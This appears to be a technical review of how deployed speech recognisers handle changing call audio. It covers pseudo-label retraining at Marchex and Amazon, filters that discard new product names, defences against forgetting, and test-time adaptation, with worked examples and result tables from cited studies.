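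In a case under the federal Wiretap Act, another court ruled for Heartland, a company that used an AI service to analyse its dental calls. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) reports that the court considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the phone service. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says this kind of litigation is still at an early stage. A supplier that tests its own recogniser on its customers' calls could face the same argument as ConverseNow, though neither case was about test sets.

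A rolling test set can work under deletion rules with short retention periods because its recordings are regularly replaced anyway. A fixed set of real calls would shrink as recordings expire or callers withdraw consent. Recordings of paid speakers who agree to long-term storage are safer for a fixed set, although acted calls are less realistic.

After the dealership deletes a batch of live calls, it can keep the old scores but cannot run a new recogniser on the recordings. It therefore has to run the outgoing and incoming recognisers on the same batch before the deletion date.

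## Does retraining on untranscribed live speech keep accuracy stable?

A rolling test set can show the dealership that accuracy has fallen, but restoring it requires retraining the recogniser on recent speech. Few companies can pay people to transcribe enough of that speech. A cheaper way is to have a recogniser transcribe the calls and train the next version on its transcripts instead of human ones. Researchers call machine transcripts used this way pseudo-labels.

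Marchex built its recogniser mostly by retraining on untranscribed live speech. In 2018, Hahm and colleagues wrote that this method let them keep the live system's performance stable as real speech changed over time. However, a recogniser trained on machine transcripts may also learn their mistakes.

### Marchex's retraining loop

Marchex started from a seed model, a ready-made recogniser trained on 1,935 hours of conversation. Walker and colleagues used it to transcribe 35 million utterances, about 25,000 hours, from Marchex's own calls. They ran it in a slow setting that considers more alternatives than a live service has time for. They then discarded up to 7 million utterances whose transcripts were very short or had a perplexity above 1,000.

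Next, employees corrected the most frequent mistakes. A program counted how often each utterance and phrase occurred in the transcripts, and employees checked the most common ones for errors. For example, they replaced "rest you" with "press two" and "retire fritcher jack" with "free tire pressure check". Each replacement applied to every transcript with the same mistake. The corrections also added about 6,000 pieces of reliable text to the 20,000 human transcripts used to build the language model that measured perplexity.

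A second round of filtering kept transcripts with low perplexity and few expected errors. The recogniser's search produces a lattice, which is a network of alternative transcripts with a probability for each. If d(y, y′) is the number of word edits between transcripts y and y′, then

expected errors in y = the sum of P(y′ | x) × d(y, y′) over all alternatives y′

Suppose the lattice gives "book a chevy tahoe service" a probability of 70%, "book a heavy tahoe service" 20% and "look at heavy tahoe service" 10%. The second differs from the first by one word and the third by three, so the first transcript has 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 expected errors.

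Finally, Walker and colleagues trained a new acoustic model on the cleanest 5,000 hours, together with 13,000 human-transcribed utterances. The new recogniser could then re-transcribe the calls more accurately to start the next cycle. Rented computers could re-transcribe 30 million utterances in 20 hours. They planned to repeat the cycle every month, but the 2017 results come from a single pass.

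| | WER, agents | WER, callers |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 22.1% | 21.6% |
| IBM's commercial service | 20.0% | 22.6% |
| Marchex's retrained recogniser | 14.3% | 17.5% |

WER fell by 35% for agents and 19% for callers, relative to the seed model. Some of the improvement came from using a larger network, with six hidden layers instead of four. Agents may have gained more because they tend to sit in quieter places and say more predictable things. Also, many of the agent-side corrections were for recorded menu prompts, which repeat word for word.

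The comparison with IBM is less certain, partly because IBM had not trained its service on Marchex's calls. Marchex's systems may also have used a language model that included text from the test utterances. The 7,000 test utterances came from the 20,000 that people had transcribed, and Walker and colleagues added text from all 20,000 to the seed model's language model. They excluded the test utterances from the later training, but don't say whether they also removed them from the language model. If they didn't, the test was easier for both of Marchex's systems than for IBM's.

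### Training on a lattice instead of one best guess

In the first version of the loop, each utterance had one pseudo-label, the recogniser's best guess. Suppose a caller says "book a chevy tahoe service", and the recogniser gives "taco" a probability of 55% and "tahoe" 45%. The pseudo-label then contains "taco", and the next version of the recogniser trains on it as if it were certainly right.

In 2018, Marchex trained on the whole lattice. The training method adjusts the acoustic model to increase

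log (total score of the accepted transcripts / total score of all possible transcripts)

With a single best guess, only the "taco" transcript counts as accepted. Making "taco" more likely and "tahoe" less likely can then raise the score, which is the opposite of what the company wants. With a lattice, both transcripts count as accepted, so moving probability from "tahoe" to "taco" doesn't raise the score. The model still learns from "book a chevy" and "service", which are the same in both. A stronger language model also re-scores the alternatives before training, and it may well score "tahoe" higher after "chevy".

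Manohar, Hadian and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Training of Acoustic Models Using Lattice-Free MMI*, developed this method on recorded phone conversations. With only 15 hours of human-transcribed speech, their recogniser had a WER of 29.2%. Adding 250 hours with best-guess pseudo-labels lowered it to 22.8%, and using lattices for the same audio lowered it to 21.9%. Human transcripts of those 250 hours would have lowered it to 18.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra audio, and the lattices reduced WER by about one more point.

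Lattices matter more when the audio a recogniser is working on differs from its training data. In *Lattice-Based Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Klejch, Fainberg and colleagues (2019) adapted a recogniser trained on Somali phone calls to Somali broadcasts, using its own transcripts of the broadcasts. Adapting with its best guesses raised WER from 57.3% to 58.2%, while adapting with lattices lowered it to 56.5%. Using only the most confident half of the best guesses also lowered WER, to 57.1%.

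A lattice contains only alternatives that the recogniser generated. If the word "Kestrio" isn't in the recogniser's vocabulary, no path through the lattice contains it. Tong, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Semi-Supervised LF-MMI Training Using Dropout*, warn that relying on the recogniser's own alternatives can bias training towards wrong ones, even when its best guess is entirely correct.

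### What Marchex's 2018 results measure

For the 2018 system, Hahm and colleagues re-transcribed the original collection of calls with the 2017 recogniser and selected about 5,500 hours. People had transcribed only 14 of those hours. The WERs below combine agents and callers and use the company's newer scoring rules.

| Recogniser | Combined WER |
|---|---|
| 2017 system | 11.5% |
| New network, trained on best guesses | 9.4% |
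| New network, trained on lattices | 8.2% |

The 1.2-point gain in the last step cannot be attributed to lattices alone. Each recogniser in the table supplied the transcripts for the next one, so the final system also learned from more accurate transcripts. Hahm and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller experiment with about 550 hours. Better transcripts cut WER from 11.3% to 10.6%, and lattices cut it only slightly further, to 10.4%. The improvement from lattices was entirely on the callers' side.

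These results are good evidence that a company can retrain on its own transcripts more than once without errors growing out of control. They don't show that accuracy stayed stable over time, because neither the training speech nor the test speech got newer between the first and last rows of the table. Every WER was measured on the same 7,000 utterances, 4.5 hours of speech from just over 3,000 calls. Hahm and colleagues deliberately kept the training calls the same so that any difference would come from the acoustic model.

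To test whether retraining kept accuracy stable, Marchex would have needed human transcripts of calls from successive months, so that it could compare the WER of a frozen recogniser and a regularly retrained one on each month's calls. A rise in only the frozen recogniser's WER would have shown that retraining kept accuracy stable, while level WER for both would have shown that retraining made no difference to stability. Marchex had more than 80,000 hours of unlabelled audio by 2018, so it lacked only the human transcripts.

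### How filters can discard new names

The loop is supposed to teach the recogniser new names, but its filters prefer transcripts that look familiar. Suppose a caller asks "do you have the kestrio", and the recogniser gets every word right. The language model used for filtering gives each of the first four words a probability of 1 in 20, and "kestrio" 1 in a million (made-up numbers). The perplexity is

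(20⁴ × 1,000,000)^(1/5) = 174

If the caller had asked for the Tahoe, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the sentence would have scored 44. When Marchex selected text for training language models, it usually set the limit between 40 and 80. A limit of 80 would keep the sentence about the Tahoe and discard the one about the Kestrio, even though both transcripts are correct.

The filter for expected errors has a similar effect. When a recogniser spreads probability over several spellings of a new name, the expected errors rise and the filter is likely to remove the utterance. But if the recogniser gives high probability to the wrong transcript "crest rio", that transcript can pass the filter, and the next version learns the same error.

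Marchex's manual corrections can help keep new names from being filtered out. If the recogniser writes "kestrio" as "crest rio" often enough for the phrase to reach the top of the frequency list, an employee can correct it before the filtering. The corrected phrase then enters the language model's training text, which lowers the perplexity of similar sentences in the next round. This works best for mistakes that recur in the same form. A new name is harder to spot if callers use it in many different sentences and the recogniser misspells it in several ways. Marchex did not report how many new names its filters removed.

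Huber and Waibel avoided part of this problem by taking the spelling of new words from lecture slides before training on pseudo-labels. They caution that a misspelling on a slide can carry over from one round of learning to the next.

### Choosing pseudo-labels after a large shift

Filtering by confidence can ruin a recogniser if the shift is large enough. In *Improved Data Selection for Domain Adaptation in ASR* (2021), Wotherspoon, Hartmann and colleagues trained a recogniser on 100 hours of British phone speech and voicemail, then adapted it to American phone conversations through four rounds of pseudo-labelling. In the hardest condition, they added noise ten times as powerful as the speech. In each round they selected 31 hours of audio, using either the recogniser's average confidence in its words or a new measure that combines its confidence in individual speech sounds with the number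 of sounds per second.

| Round | Distinct words, selected by word confidence | WER | Distinct words, selected by the new measure | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | – | 69.6% | – | 69.6% |
| 1 | 3,459 | 65.2% | 8,907 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 266 | 74.4% | 8,088 | 59.7% |
| 3 | 92 | 83.1% | 7,369 | 58.7% |
| 4 | 78 | 90.5% | 7,028 | 59.2% |

By the fourth round, the 31 hours of audio selected by word confidence contained only 78 different words, compared with 6,277 in a random selection. In very noisy audio, a recogniser may write down a few easy words and skip the rest. Its confidence in those words can be high, and the skipped words have no confidence scores to lower the average. Each new version learned from these incomplete transcripts and left out more words, until 88.2% of the words in the test were missing. Counting sounds per second exposes such transcripts because they contain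 too few sounds for the length of the audio.

The better measure also worked on audio compressed with an MP3 codec at 8 kbps, where WER fell from 70.4% to 30.1% over the four rounds. Training on human transcripts of all the American audio gave 21.6%. The noise and compression were simulated. Marchex's recogniser started from a much safer WER of about 22% and showed no sign of this kind of collapse.

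How strictly to filter seems to depend on how good the pseudo-labels are. In *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR*, Rangappa, Carofilis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on all or part of 7,500 hours of untranscribed call-centre conversations and tested it on 18 hours of human-transcribed calls.

| Training speech | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| All 7,500 hours | 12.3% |
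| 100 hours chosen at random | 13.3% |
| 100 hours with names, balanced by type of name | 12.5% |
| 100 hours on which three recognisers nearly agreed | 12.2% |

A hundred well-chosen hours of speech did as well as 7,500, so frequent retraining would need far less data. The same study also tested a program that predicts which transcripts are bad. The program was trained on recordings of meetings, and it caught only 48% of the call-centre segments with a WER above 50%.

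Selecting data by agreement between recognisers gave the lowest overall WER, but it may be the worst choice for new products, since recognisers are likely to disagree about a name none of them has learned. Rangappa and colleagues had no human labels for the names in their calls, so they could not check whether their name-based selection did better on names.

In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One first trained an offline recogniser, the teacher, on 13 hours of human-transcribed bank calls. The teacher then transcribed another 44 hours to help train a second recogniser of the same size, which has to work while the customer is still talking. The second recogniser's WER was 13.60% before any adaptation, 10.68% after training on the human transcripts and 9.80% when the teacher's transcripts (pseudo-labels) were added. Discarding the least confident pseudo-labels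 never helped in tests on two collections of company earnings calls. This may be partly because the teacher had already adapted to this kind of speech. The filtered sets were also smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from that of the amount of audio.

When pseudo-labels are poor, filtering them can reduce the harm from retraining but does little to improve accuracy. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) reports that under a strong change of accent, retraining on unfiltered pseudo-labels lowered accuracy, while retraining on filtered ones left the accuracy of the stronger of two recognisers roughly unchanged.

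A company can also keep the difficult recordings and transcribe them again later. *Confidence Score Guided Incremental and Speaker Adaptive Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) adds recordings of elderly people to training in order of confidence, and improves the remaining labels as the recogniser gets better. This consistently beat discarding the low-confidence speech, and the lowest-confidence labels improved most. For a dealership whose recogniser needs to learn "Kestrio", this seems more promising than a filter, provided a later version of the recogniser gets the name right.

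### Mistakes that the teacher always makes

If a teacher always makes the same mistake, confidence filtering may not remove it. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, tried to correct such mistakes in the recogniser's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took speech that had human transcripts and trained two copies of a recogniser on it, one with the human transcripts and one with pseudo-labels. The difference between the two sets of weights gives a rough measure of what pseudo-labels do to a recogniser. They then added a scaled version of it to a recogniser trained on pseudo-labels for new accents:

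corrected weights = pseudo-label weights + λ × (human-transcript weights − pseudo-label weights, both from the first set of accents)

The experiments used English spoken with ten African accents, and λ, the strength of the correction, was chosen without any transcripts of the new accents. For the small Whisper model, average word error rate (WER) was 47.2% after ordinary training on pseudo-labels, 48.8% with confidence filtering and 45.0% with the correction. For the tiny model, the correction cut WER from 89.3% to 57.7%, a relative reduction of 35%, which is the paper's headline figure. But training the tiny model on human transcripts of the same accents gave a WER of 62.6%. Training without those transcripts should not normally beat training with them, so the tiny model's results are probably unstable.

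*ReHear* (2026) uses a language model that can process audio to correct the pseudo-labels between rounds of training. The finished recogniser doesn't need the language model, so it runs as fast as before.

The largest recent improvement comes from changing how the recogniser uses its pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), the recogniser being trained, called the student, produces four transcripts of each utterance. Each transcript gets a reward of 1 minus its WER against the pseudo-label. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the transcripts that scored above the average of the four and less likely to produce the others.

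Suppose the caller says "book a chevy tahoe service", but the pseudo-label has "taco" instead of "tahoe".

| Student's transcript | Differences from the pseudo-label | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| book a chevy tahoe service | 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| book a chevy tahoe service | 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| book a heavy tahoe service | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| book chevy tahoe service | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

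All four transcripts contain "tahoe" where the pseudo-label wrongly has "taco", so they all lose the same amount of reward and their ranking doesn't change. The student still learns to prefer the correct transcript over the two with other mistakes. It would learn the pseudo-label's error only if one of the four contained "taco", because that transcript would get the highest reward.

Kumar and colleagues started with a student model trained only on audiobooks, which had a WER of 66.44% on banking calls. They then trained it on 54 hours of such calls and tested it on 6.55 hours.

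| Source of transcripts | WER of the transcripts | Student's WER, ordinary training | Student's WER, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.42% | 32.11% | 14.06% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 14.61% | 17.21% | 12.17% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 11.05% | 13.83% | 11.35% |
| People | – | 10.27% | 10.78% |

The student copied nearly every wrong word in its pseudo-labels under ordinary training. Training with rewards reduced this to 68% when the pseudo-label had a single error and 27% when it had 11 or more. The paper's summary includes only the 27% figure. Rewards had no advantage when people wrote the transcripts, so the method helps specifically with faulty transcripts.

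The student can learn only from transcripts it produces itself. Kumar and colleagues found that their English-trained student could not learn Hindi this way, because none of its guesses were in Hindi script. New product names may pose the same problem. Even if the pseudo-label correctly contains "kestrio", the student gets no extra reward for the name until one of its guesses contains it.

None of these recent studies reports a test on speech recorded after the training speech. Rangappa, Liu, Kumar, Lin and their colleagues each used a fixed test set from the same collection as the training audio. They measured how well a recogniser adapts to a new kind of speech, not how long the improvement lasts.

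### Amazon's wake-word detector

Amazon first used pseudo-labels to follow changes in its live audio for wake-word detection, a simpler task than transcription. A wake-word detector detects only whether somebody has said one phrase, such as "Alexa". *Wakeword Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Parthasarathi, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the audio that a deployed detector accepts affects what Amazon has available for training the next version. If the detector often misses the phrase from people with a certain accent, for example, few of those recordings will be available to correct the fault. Each update also changes which audio the detector accepts, so it can cause a distribution shift even when its users stay the same.

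The method uses a larger teacher model that takes in more of the surrounding audio but was not trained on the new kind of speech. The teacher scores each recording, and the method labels recordings above an upper threshold as the wake word, labels those below a lower threshold as other speech, and discards the rest. Parthasarathi and colleagues set the thresholds using human-labeled recordings to keep the error rate among these pseudo-labels low.

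The thresholds create a new bias, because the teacher may be confident about one class more often than the other. Suppose half of the human-labelled recordings contain the wake word, but the teacher confidently labels 80,000 recordings as containing it and 20,000 as not. Keeping a random quarter of the 80,000 restores the even split. In an experiment with 1,000 hours of pseudo-labelled speech, a detector trained without this resampling did 21% worse on the original kind of speech than one trained on human labels, while a detector trained with it did only 3% worse.

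Amazon measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of activations in which nobody had said the wake word:

false discovery rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct activations)

The study compared detectors at settings where they missed the same share of real wake words. The first experiment added 200,000 hours of pseudo-labelled audio to 8,000 human-labelled hours, all recorded by devices across a room from the speaker. The second moved a smaller detector from those devices to mobile phones, using 12,000 hours of human-labelled audio and 16,000 hours of pseudo-labelled phone audio.

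| Change | Fall in false discovery rate, new kind of audio | Fall in false discovery rate, original kind |
|---|---|---|
| Newer audio from room devices | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Room devices to mobile phones | 52.0% | 20.0% |

These are relative changes, and Amazon didn't publish the underlying rates. If 10% of activations had been false before, a 14.3% fall would bring the rate to 8.6%. Much of the 200,000 hours was unnecessary. When training included no human-labelled speech, 64,000 hours improved results on newer audio by 10.1%, and 200,000 hours improved them by 9.6%.

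The thresholds could have caused the detector to learn only from easy recordings, so Parthasarathi and colleagues checked its performance on recordings that were hard for the teacher to label. The detector improved on the hard recordings of the newer kind of audio, but not on those of the original kind.

The method assumes that the share of recordings containing the wake word is the same before and after the shift. That may be reasonable for a new microphone. If the share changes, the resampling will push the training data towards the old proportion. The equivalent assumption for a recogniser would be that P(y), the frequency of each text, stays the same, but a product launch breaks that assumption immediately. The detector never has to transcribe an unfamiliar word, so the results are better evidence about changes in sound than about new names.

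The test recordings for the new conditions came from the same distribution as the pseudo-labelled training audio. Results on them therefore show that the detector adapted to a change, but not how well it performed afterwards.

### Following a recogniser through 2021

*ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, 2022), from another Amazon team, came closer to measuring stability in a recogniser that transcribes speech. The team took a recogniser trained on voice-assistant speech up to the end of 2020 and updated it with 180,000 hours of speech from January to June 2021. A larger recogniser transcribed all the new speech. The system used each recording once and deleted it within about ten minutes, which would also suit a company that can't store its customers' calls.

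People had transcribed separate test recordings from each of those six months, about 70 hours a month. Another test set had 22 hours of utterances containing words or short phrases that had become at least five times as common as in 2020. The table compares the updated recogniser with the one from the end of 2020.

| Speech from 2021 | Relative fall in WER |
|---|---|
| January to March | 1.5% |
| April to June | 3.1% |
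| Phrases that had become much more common | 24.0% |

The update greatly improved recognition of new phrases but had little effect on overall accuracy, because those phrases are a small part of what people say. If WER was 10%, a relative fall of 3.1% would lower it by about 0.3 percentage points. The updated recogniser also did slightly worse on most older speech, an example of forgetting.

The gain was twice as large in the second quarter. The old recogniser may have been gradually falling behind, but the gain could also be larger because the last updates used speech from those months. The published figures are all relative to the old recogniser, with no monthly WER. They show that updating was better than leaving the recogniser alone for six months, but not whether customers got the same accuracy in June as in January.

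The recogniser learned many new phrases even though its teacher's own training had stopped in 2020. Many of the phrases were probably not entirely new, and the larger teacher must have transcribed a good share of them correctly. An older teacher was less useful in a separate experiment, where Chennupati and colleagues trained the same small recogniser with three different teachers and tested it on speech from January to March 2021. Its WER fell by 7.8% and 6.3% with two teachers trained on speech up to 2020, but by only 2.9% with one trained on speech up to 2019. The oldest teacher had also been trained on about 100,000 hours instead of 480,000, so its age doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a company that updates its recogniser every month may eventually have to update the teacher as well.

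Errors are harder to control without a stronger teacher. Rao, Chennupati and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Self-Learning with Weak Supervision for Speech Recognition*, used speech from the same six months but had the recogniser learn from a running average of its own recent versions. WER fell by 8.3% on the newly common phrases but rose by 6.1% on general requests. When they updated the teacher after every training step, training broke down completely, and they suspected that errors were feeding back into the labels.

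They then added feedback from outside the loop. If someone cancels a request or immediately repeats it, the first transcript was probably wrong. With feedback on whether the assistant had picked out the right details, the gain on newly common phrases rose to 12.1% and the loss on general requests shrank to 1.6%. They simulated this feedback using a second system's interpretation of each request. In a related test with feedback alone, adding heavy random noise to it cut the gain on those phrases from 14.5% to 4.4%, so the benefit with real customers would depend on how reliably their behaviour reveals a mistake.

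## Can a recogniser keep learning without losing what it could already do?

Amazon's updated recogniser lost accuracy on older speech. This loss, called forgetting, happens because a neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on this month's calls changes those weights to reduce errors on those calls, without accounting for the errors this causes on other speech.

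Suppose the dealership retrains its recogniser only on calls from the weeks after the Kestrio launch, and few of those callers have Scottish accents. With made-up numbers, the result might be:

| Calls | Share of live words | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Kestrio | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Other subjects, common accents | 75% | 9% | 9% |
| Other subjects, Scottish accents | 5% | 15% | 25% |
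| **All calls** | | **13.5%** | **12.0%** |

Overall WER falls by 1.5 points while WER for Scottish callers rises by 10 points. The same could happen for callers with older phones, or for calls about a subject that nobody mentions in the launch month, such as winter tyres.

Whether new training harms old speech depends on the gradients. A gradient lists how much the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. One training step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient for new speech, g(new). The effect on old speech is roughly

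change in old error ≈ −η × (g(old) · g(new))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a network with two weights, let g(new) be (1, 2). If g(old) is (2, 1), the product is 4, so the step reduces errors on old speech too. If g(old) is (1, −1), the product is −1 and old speech gets worse.

### Defences against forgetting

The simplest defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes some old recordings into the new training data so that errors on old speech still affect every update. If deletion rules prevent a company from keeping customers' calls, it can replay recordings it has paid for instead.

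A second defence limits how the weights change. One version adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ × the sum of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

Weights that matter a lot for old speech get a high importance, and λ sets the overall strength. Another version, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each step that would affect old speech. In the harmful example above, it replaces the step direction (1, 2) with (1.5, 1.5), whose product with g(old) is zero. The step still reduces errors on new speech. The protection is only approximate, because g(old) changes as the weights move.

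Engineers can also freeze the old weights and train a small add-on module. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the module might be two tables of 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000 numbers, whose product the recogniser adds to the original weights. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing the module restores the old recogniser exactly. While the module is active, though, it can still reduce accuracy on the kinds of speech the old recogniser handled well, so the company may need a way to decide which calls should use the module.

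The last option is to merge the old and new recognisers by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

Engineers can merge an old and a new recogniser by averaging their weights, with α as the new one's share. With α at 0.3, the merged recogniser is closer to the old one. Merging tends to work only if the new recogniser started from the old one's weights, and engineers have to choose α by testing on both old and new speech.

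### MoDiCoL's sequence of changes

*MoDiCoL* (Pekarek Rosin, Kerzel and Wermter, 2026) compared several of these defences on a sequence of changes chosen to differ from one another. Its dataset has 8,100 clips totalling 18.8 hours of speech, 14.1 of them synthetic. Synthesis supplied combinations that existing collections lack, such as impaired speech with particular accents.

They used a small English version of Whisper. Before any training, its WER on each kind of speech was:

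| Stage | What changes | Mean WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing: clearly read audiobooks | 7.4% | 0% |
| Acoustic | Noise and distance from the microphone | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Speaker | Children, elderly people, impairments and accents | 87.3% | 28.6% |
| Language | Medical and air-traffic vocabulary, conversation | 141.7% | 42.9% |
| Combined | Several of these at once | 43.4% | 20.0% |

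The means are far above the medians because, for a few clips, Whisper produced long stretches of text that were not in the audio. Surprisingly, the combined changes were not the hardest.

The researchers then trained Whisper on the four changes one after another, showing it each new clip once. They tried three orders, always with the combined stage last. They measured forgetting as the average rise in WER on earlier stages, from the end of each stage's training to the end of the sequence.

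| Training method | Final average WER | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New speech only | 34.1% ± 8.6 | 24.6 |
| Keeping internal representations similar | 34.3% ± 8.8 | 22.3 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 26.9% ± 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Replay of 5% of old clips | 25.8% ± 11.3 | 12.9 |
| Replay of 10% of old clips | 17.3% ± 0.5 | 1.8 |
| All four stages together | 27.2% ± 2.3 | – |

Replaying 10% of the old clips nearly eliminated forgetting and gave similar results in every order. With 5%, results depended heavily on the order. Orthogonal gradient descent halved forgetting without storing any old speech.

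The exact figures may not be reliable. Training on all stages together should normally give the best result, yet replay beat it by ten points. Replay may have gained from showing some clips more than once, and invented text in a few clips can change these averages a lot. The sequence is also much harsher than most services would experience, since it moves between groups as different as children and air-traffic controllers, and a call centre's customers don't change that completely from month to month.

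### Amazon's updates on successive months

Amazon's ILASR experiments studied the milder shifts in speech to a live voice assistant. Chennupati and colleagues ran six months of updates with and without replaying some of their older, human-transcribed speech. The table shows changes in WER relative to the recogniser from the end of 2020.

| Test speech | New speech only | With replay |
|---|---|---|
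| Phrases that became common in 2021 | 24.0% lower | 20.1% lower |
| General requests, 2021 | 0.4% lower | 1.2% lower |
| General requests, 2020 | 0.7% higher | No change |
| General requests, 2018–19 | 2.6% higher | 1.2% higher |
| Messages, 2018–19 | 3.4% higher | 2.8% higher |

All the losses were small. Replay roughly halved the loss on the oldest general requests, but it also reduced the gain on new phrases.

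A second experiment tracked forgetting month by month. The team took a recogniser trained on speech up to the end of 2019 and updated it every month from January to September 2020. On test recordings from the first half of the year, it improved at first and then got worse with later updates, though it stayed better than the original. On recordings from July to September, it kept improving. This is good evidence that forgetting can begin within months on a real service.

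However, the order of the training speech mattered little. Processing the six months of 2021 chronologically gave nearly the same results as shuffling them, with relative differences of at most 1.7%. Order mattered a lot in MoDiCoL, probably because its changes were abrupt. The dealership therefore has more reason to worry about forgetting after a sudden change, such as a move to a new phone system, than during routine monthly updates.

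### Adapting while a customer is speaking

Monthly updates are too slow for a caller who rings from a noisy workshop today. Test-time adaptation changes the recogniser during use, without a transcript. Most versions try to make its output more certain, which they measure by entropy:

H = −(1/L) × the sum of p × log(p) over all possible outputs and all L time steps

Here p is the probability the recogniser gives to an output, such as a letter, at one time step. The entropy is 0.69 when two possible outputs have probabilities of 55% and 45%, 0.33 when they have 90% and 10%, and zero when they have 100% and 0%.

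A typical method works like this:

1. The recogniser transcribes the utterance, and a program calculates the entropy.
2. The program works out how to change a few weights to lower the entropy, and changes them slightly. It often chooses the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.
3. It repeats these steps, perhaps ten times, and the adjusted recogniser writes the final transcript.
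4. The recogniser either returns to its original weights or carries the changes forward to the next utterance.

This can help because noise tends to shift the network's internal signals in a consistent direction. *E-BATS* (Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal signals for clean and altered speech. With artificial noise, the shift in their average was 7.8 times as large as the change in their spread. An adjustment that makes the recogniser more certain about the clear parts of an utterance can therefore correct the unclear parts too. For changes in speaking style, the shift in the average was only about an eighth as large as with noise, so there is less for this kind of adjustment to correct.

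### Resetting or carrying changes forward

Returning to the original weights after each utterance is safe, but the recogniser has to adapt to the same noisy workshop again every time. Lin, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech*, tried to keep the safety of resetting while retaining what the recogniser learns from earlier utterances. Their method has a slow set of weights, which it updates once every five utterances using the average loss over those five. For each utterance, it makes a temporary copy of the slow weights, adapts the copy quickly and discards it after transcription.

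The method also resets the slow weights when the sound has probably changed. After adapting to about 50 utterances, it saves a copy of the recogniser and measures, on the next 50, how much lower the copy's loss is than the original recogniser's. If this advantage later shrinks by more than two standard errors, which is more than chance would explain, the method returns the slow weights to their original values.

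The researchers tested this on 10,000 LibriSpeech utterances with ten kinds of added noise. The noise changed after every 20 to 500 utterances.

| Strategy | WER |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.0% |
| Reset after every utterance | 53.3% |
| Carry every change forward | 100.3% |
| Fast–slow, no resets | 43.2% |
| Fast–slow, reset every 50 utterances | 45.2% |
| Fast–slow, reset whenever the noise really changed | 39.5% |
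| Fast–slow, automatic resets | 35.8% |

Automatic resets worked better than resets timed to the actual changes in noise, probably because adapting to one noise sometimes helped with the next. On a graphics card, the method took 0.066 seconds of computing per second of speech, compared with 0.080 seconds for resetting after every utterance, because it used fewer adaptation steps. Its advantage was smaller on CHiME-3, a collection with street, café and bus noise, where WER was 21.7% with the method, 23.3% with resetting after every utterance and 30.0% without adaptation. With milder added noise, resetting after every utterance sometimes worked better.

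Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) noticed that adaptation sometimes replaced correct words with similar-sounding ones, so that "cargo back" became "car go back". Another early method, their *LI-TTA*, used a large language model to correct each transcript, then trained the recogniser towards the correction while also lowering the entropy of its output. Average WER over 11 test sets was 39.2% without adaptation, 31.7% with the best earlier method and 30.2% with LI-TTA. On six non-native accents, the figures were 17.4%, 14.4% and 13.1%. The researchers favoured test sets whose correct transcripts were easy for a language model to predict. Sentences with new product names are harder to predict, and a language model might "correct" those names to familiar words.

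### Results from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Lin and Lee (2025) found in *SUTA-LM* that adaptation can interfere with an ordinary language model. On Spanish-accented English, using a language model to choose among possible transcripts gave a word error rate of 15.4%, but adapting the recogniser first raised this to 16.5%. The best number of adaptation steps was eight for one kind of noise but only a single step for the Spanish accent. Their method chooses the number of steps for each utterance based on the recogniser's confidence and how plausible the transcript is as English.

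Other methods avoid calculating weight changes, which takes a lot of memory. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this memory use as a problem common to most speech adaptation. E-BATS, for example, changes no weights and instead adds one list of 512 numbers to the recogniser's internal signals. It tries 50 versions of the list at a time and uses the best ones to guide the next 50. Its peak memory use was between a sixth and a half of that of weight-changing methods.

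Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a recogniser built on a large language model in *SLM-TTA* by changing 2.58 million of its 5.6 billion weights, or about 0.05%. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (Fang, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents ASR-TRA, which replaces entropy with scores from a separate network that rates how well each of several transcripts matches the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more accurate way to lower entropy in recognisers like Whisper, where each piece of the transcript depends on the pieces before it. The earlier shortcut adjusted the probabilities along one transcript but did not account for how this changes which transcripts are likely.

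| Method | Recogniser | Test speech | WER before | WER after | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUTA-LM | wav2vec 2.0 Base | 18 sets with noise, accents or talks | 27.9% | 19.9% | Under half that of 20 fixed steps plus a language model |
| E-BATS | wav2vec 2.0 Base | CHiME-3 | 34.2% | 24.0% | No timings, but possibly too slow for live use |
| SLM-TTA | Phi-4-Multimodal | LibriSpeech with added noise | 5.8% | 5.0% | Described as minimal, without timings |
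| ASR-TRA | Whisper Tiny | LibriSpeech with eight added noises | 32.7% | 28.6% | 0.72 seconds per utterance |
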